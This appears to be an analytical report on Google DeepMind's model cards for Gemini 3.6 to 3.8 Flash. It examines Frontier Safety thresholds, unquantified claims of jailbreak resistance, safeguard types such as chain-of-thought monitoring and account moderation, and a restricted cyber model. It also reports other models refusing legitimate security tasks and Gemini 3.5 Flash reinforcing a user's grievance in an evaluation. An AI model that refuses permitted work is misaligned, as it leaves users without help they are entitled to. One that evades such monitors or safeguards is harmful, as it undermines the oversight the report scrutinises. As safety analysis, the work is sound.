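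The newer model's result does not show that 3.6 Flash was also above the alert threshold. The newer model may have reached it because of the gain in biology between July and August. The tests may also have changed since February. Google had already revised the Framework once in a way that affected which models reached the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the older version, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model with better scores in biology, did not reach the threshold under version 3.0, which Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. Perhaps even 3.1 Pro would have reached the threshold in the August tests. Google would have to run all three models through the same tests to find out, and the August card has no CBRN results for the two older ones.

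Whether 3.6 Flash reached an alert threshold matters even though there was probably never any doubt that it was below the CCL, because Google must respond when a model reaches an alert threshold. In July, Google reported additional tests only for cyber, the one domain where it knew that earlier models in the series had reached the threshold. If 3.6 Flash had also reached the threshold in CBRN, the comparison with 3.1 Pro would not have shown it.

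The alert threshold is only slightly below the CCL, so a model that reaches the alert threshold should normally have reached the lower TCL already. In the August result, however, Google DeepMind says that 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the TCL. It explains that the model lacked the depth needed to complete "priority harm journeys", but in the next row of the same table it reports that some experts did get usable information for a full harm journey. The card does not explain this discrepancy. The two levels may use different scenarios, or the alert threshold may depend on what a few experts achieve while the TCL depends on typical results.

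In late July, Google DeepMind's page about the Framework listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. In mid-August, Google DeepMind wrote in the card that it would soon publish a separate Framework report on Gemini 3.7, with a longer account of the tests. By 3 September, the card linked to that report.

### The same argument for Gemini 3.8 Flash

In September, Google DeepMind went back to relying on tests of an earlier model. It writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases over 3.7 Flash in the Framework's domains and is therefore unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL. The wording is almost the same as in July, but the argument is better in two ways. The conclusion now covers TCLs, and the tests were only a few weeks old and were run on the model's direct predecessor.

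In another respect, the argument is weaker than it was in July. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold in both cyber and CBRN, so two domains now lacked the usual margin for improvement. Google DeepMind's reasoning in July implies that 3.8 Flash should have had additional tests in both, but the September card doesn't mention any.

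## What is known about the strengthened safeguards, and how did outsiders receive the card?

Google strengthened its safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it has not published what it changed or how well the new safeguards work. Most launch coverage mentioned the safeguards in a sentence or not at all, and no safety researcher appears to have reviewed the card.

### What Google claims

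In the July card, Google DeepMind writes that it enhanced the safeguards to make the model "more resistant to jailbreaks". In the launch post, Google calls the model "substantially more resistant". In both, the company adds that it trained the model to refuse as few beneficial requests as possible.

Neither text gives a measured rate of resistance. Neither says which model 3.6 Flash is more resistant than, although Google presumably means 3.5 Flash.

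Without a rate, "substantially" could describe very different results. If testers tried the same jailbreaks on an old and a new model, Google could fairly call the improvement substantial whether the success rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. An attacker would need about five attempts on average to get past the new model's safeguards in the first case and about 100 in the second. Even a 1% rate is not very reassuring if people can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

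Google's own Framework describes suitable evidence, namely tests of how often a model with its safeguards in place refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks. Google suggests considering the two results together, which makes sense because a model that refuses every plainly worded request may still answer the same request in disguise. Google may well have run such tests on 3.6 Flash, since it would otherwise have had little basis for writing "substantially", but it has not published any results.

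In the card's section on known limitations, Google DeepMind also writes that it is still working on jailbreak resistance and has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". This is broader than the other passage, which names only CBRN and cyber, because the Frontier Safety Framework also covers manipulation, machine learning R&D and misalignment. The narrower wording is probably more accurate. Google DeepMind repeated the sentence word for word in the August card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so readers of that card can't tell whether "recently" refers to the July changes or to new ones.

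### Which safeguards could these be?

Google lists six kinds of safeguard against misuse in the Framework, as examples of what it may apply when a model reaches a TCL or CCL:

- safety post-training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests
- monitoring and analysis of users' inputs, the model's outputs and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers)
- account moderation, such as suspending people who repeatedly try to misuse the model
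- detecting jailbreaks and patching the weaknesses they exploit
- user verification
- bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report weaknesses

The July card does not specify which of these Google used or strengthened. For more on mitigations, it refers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which came out in February and so is unlikely to explain a change made for a July model.

The kind of safeguard matters because each one stops a different sort of attacker. Safety training may stop someone who asks once and gives up. Account moderation is more useful against someone who makes 100 attempts, if Google notices the attempts and the attacker can't open another account. A monitor can catch a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model, but it can also block a harmless answer that looks similar.

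Google has good reason to keep some details private, since an attacker who knows what a monitor looks for can try to avoid it. That reason doesn't apply to naming the kinds of safeguard or publishing an overall success rate. Three months later, Google disclosed more in the safety report for its next flagship, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which has separate sections on safeguards that operate while the model is in use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and special access for trusted users. Those sections are about Gemini 4, so they don't establish what protected 3.6 Flash in July.

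### Why strengthen safeguards below the critical level?

Google inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL. The Framework would have allowed Google to release the model on that basis alone, but it also says that Google applies mitigations throughout a model's life and, "where appropriate, before T/CCLs are reached".

Google had a specific reason to act early on cyber, because earlier Gemini 3 models had passed the alert threshold. The stronger cyber safeguards may have come from the response plan that passing the threshold requires, although Google does not say so.

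The reason is less obvious for CBRN, where 3.1 Pro had stayed below the alert threshold. Google may have been responding to the lower CBRN threshold it introduced in April, or it may have expected its next models to come closer to the CCL. Gemini 3.7 Flash did reach the CBRN alert threshold in August. Whatever the reason, acting early was sensible, because the inference from 3.1 Pro could have been wrong and safeguards are much more useful if they are in place before someone discovers the mistake.

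CCLs don't take mitigations into account, so the stronger safeguards don't support the conclusion that 3.6 Flash was below the CCLs, and a successful jailbreak would not disprove it. The safeguards are meant to limit misuse of whatever the model can do, including serious harm that is too small to meet the Framework's definition of severe.

This also explains why Google could release the model without publishing evidence that the safeguards work. The Framework requires Google to assess them only once a model reaches a TCL or CCL. By Google's assessment of the model, omitting the figures does not appear to break the Framework's rules, but outsiders have only the company's word for a claim it used in its marketing.

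### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and restricted access

Google was stricter with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the version of 3.5 Flash that it fine-tuned for security work. Because an attacker could use the model to find and exploit flaws, Google reserved it for governments and trusted partners, who would get it through CodeMender, Google's agent for securing code. The Framework supports this approach, since it treats the scale of a release as one factor in the risk and says that small, private releases may be much less dangerous than public ones.

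*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that a Google security team used the model to examine the company's own systems, and within two hours it had found flaws in public interfaces that would let an outsider run code remotely. It also found a memory flaw in a sensitive service and wrote a completely reliable exploit that got around two standard protections. Defenders can use such an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and urgent, but a criminal could use it without changing it.

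Google's Big Sleep team built a separate test of whether models could find critical, well-hidden flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Popa and Flynn report that the specialised 3.5 Flash Cyber "significantly surpassed" both the standard 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. That gap supports Google's decision to restrict 3.5 Flash Cyber and release 3.6 Flash to everyone.

The comparison does not show how well the safeguards on 3.6 Flash work. Google ran the specialised model without safety guardrails to measure its full capabilities. Popa and Flynn don't say whether the guardrails were also off for the two standard models. If they were on, some of the gap may come from refusals rather than a lack of skill.

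In another test, Google gave three models the same number of runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. The restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, found 55 confirmed problems, the public 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The restricted model found only about 17% more than the public 3.5 Flash, though ten of its findings were missed by both other models. Popa and Flynn report no V8 result for 3.6 Flash, but it has better coding scores than 3.5 Flash, so it is unlikely to do much worse. Its safeguards therefore probably restrict access to a fair amount of useful skill.

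Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. In a test using real Chrome code changes, Popa and Flynn left out competitors' versions more recent than Opus 4.6 because they refused the tasks. Google's customers could run into similar refusals. Google sells CodeMender with its generally available models for scanning and repairing code, and a model that refused to look for flaws would be no use for that. This is presumably one of the "beneficial uses" for which Google tried to limit refusals. The automated score for unjustified refusals rose only slightly, but Google does not say whether that test includes questions about security or biology, so the score is weak evidence of how the new safeguards affect people in those fields.

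### The launch coverage

Journalists wrote mostly about price, efficiency and the missing Gemini 3.5 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*, described Google as answering "a summer of being outrun" with cheaper models instead of a bigger one. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that Google's Logan Kilpatrick had responded to criticism on X by saying that efficiency, usability and lower cost were the explicit goals.

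The Decoder and Thurrott's *Google Releases New Gemini 3.6 Flash* each mentioned the stronger CBRN and cyber safeguards in a sentence but left out the claim about jailbreaks. Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini 3.5 line with trio of new models* (2026) did not mention the safeguards.

Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quoted the full claim, including "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks". The article did not address how Google had measured this, which its computer security readers might have wanted to know. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO also repeated the claim in one sentence, attributing it to Google.

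The four articles in The Decoder, Thurrott, Android Authority and Help Net Security do not mention the model card. The launch post was easier to use because it had the prices, the main benchmark results and a quotable line about safety in one place. As a result, the articles' readers saw either the stronger version of the jailbreak claim or no version of it, and did not learn about the worse tone score or that Google relied on tests of an older model.

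The restricted cyber model attracted more interest than the safeguards on the public one. Punto Informatico's *Google lancia Gemini 3.6 Flash, che fine ha fatto Gemini 3.5 Pro?* called the cyber model's limited release an interesting sign that specialised security models were becoming a separate category, and compared it with Anthropic's Mythos.

### Experts and users

Nobody appears to have published expert commentary on the 3.6 Flash card or an independent test of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. Outsiders therefore seem to have neither confirmed nor publicly disproved Google's claim that the model became more resistant.

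In late 2025, the South Korean startup Aim Intelligence claimed to have jailbroken Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the series, but Gizbot noted that the company had not published its prompts or full results. The claim predates the July safeguards, so even if accurate, it is not evidence of whether they work.

*Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, a post on Google's developer forum, covers a different kind of safety problem and includes results for the predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It reports on eight models from three companies in 14 short scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash had two severe failures that no other company's models had. In one it took sides in a dispute on very little information, and in the other it reinforced a user's sense of grievance. Neither failure requires a jailbreak, and the stronger CBRN and cyber protections would probably have no effect on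 them. The July card has no results for such conversations.

The lack of expert comment on the card is not very surprising. It accompanied a cheaper model, reused much of the May card's text, and described the new safeguards in only two sentences. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a detailed review when Google published a 217-page safety report for its new flagship. In that review, titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, he welcomed the report but found it frustrating because he often had no way to tell what the scores meant.

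Mowshowitz was criticizing a later document, but one of his remarks also applies to the July card. Google wrote that Argon's red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and he commented that this wording did not make him feel great. Google DeepMind had used the same phrase in July for the child-safety tests of 3.6 Flash.

Users complained mainly about quality. Huxiu's *Google发布Gemini 3.6 Flash等三个新模型，但网友评价并不高* (2026), a republished version of the APPSO article, opens with a summary of reactions from people who had tried the model. They reported wrong word choices in Chinese, images that did not follow their instructions, muddled memory and errors in using tools. Some thought the model had got worse overall. The summary does not mention excessive refusals, but this only weakly supports Google's claim to have limited them, because the article appeared within a day of the launch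 and the people most likely to run into the new safeguards are biologists, chemists and security researchers, who make up a small share of Gemini's users.
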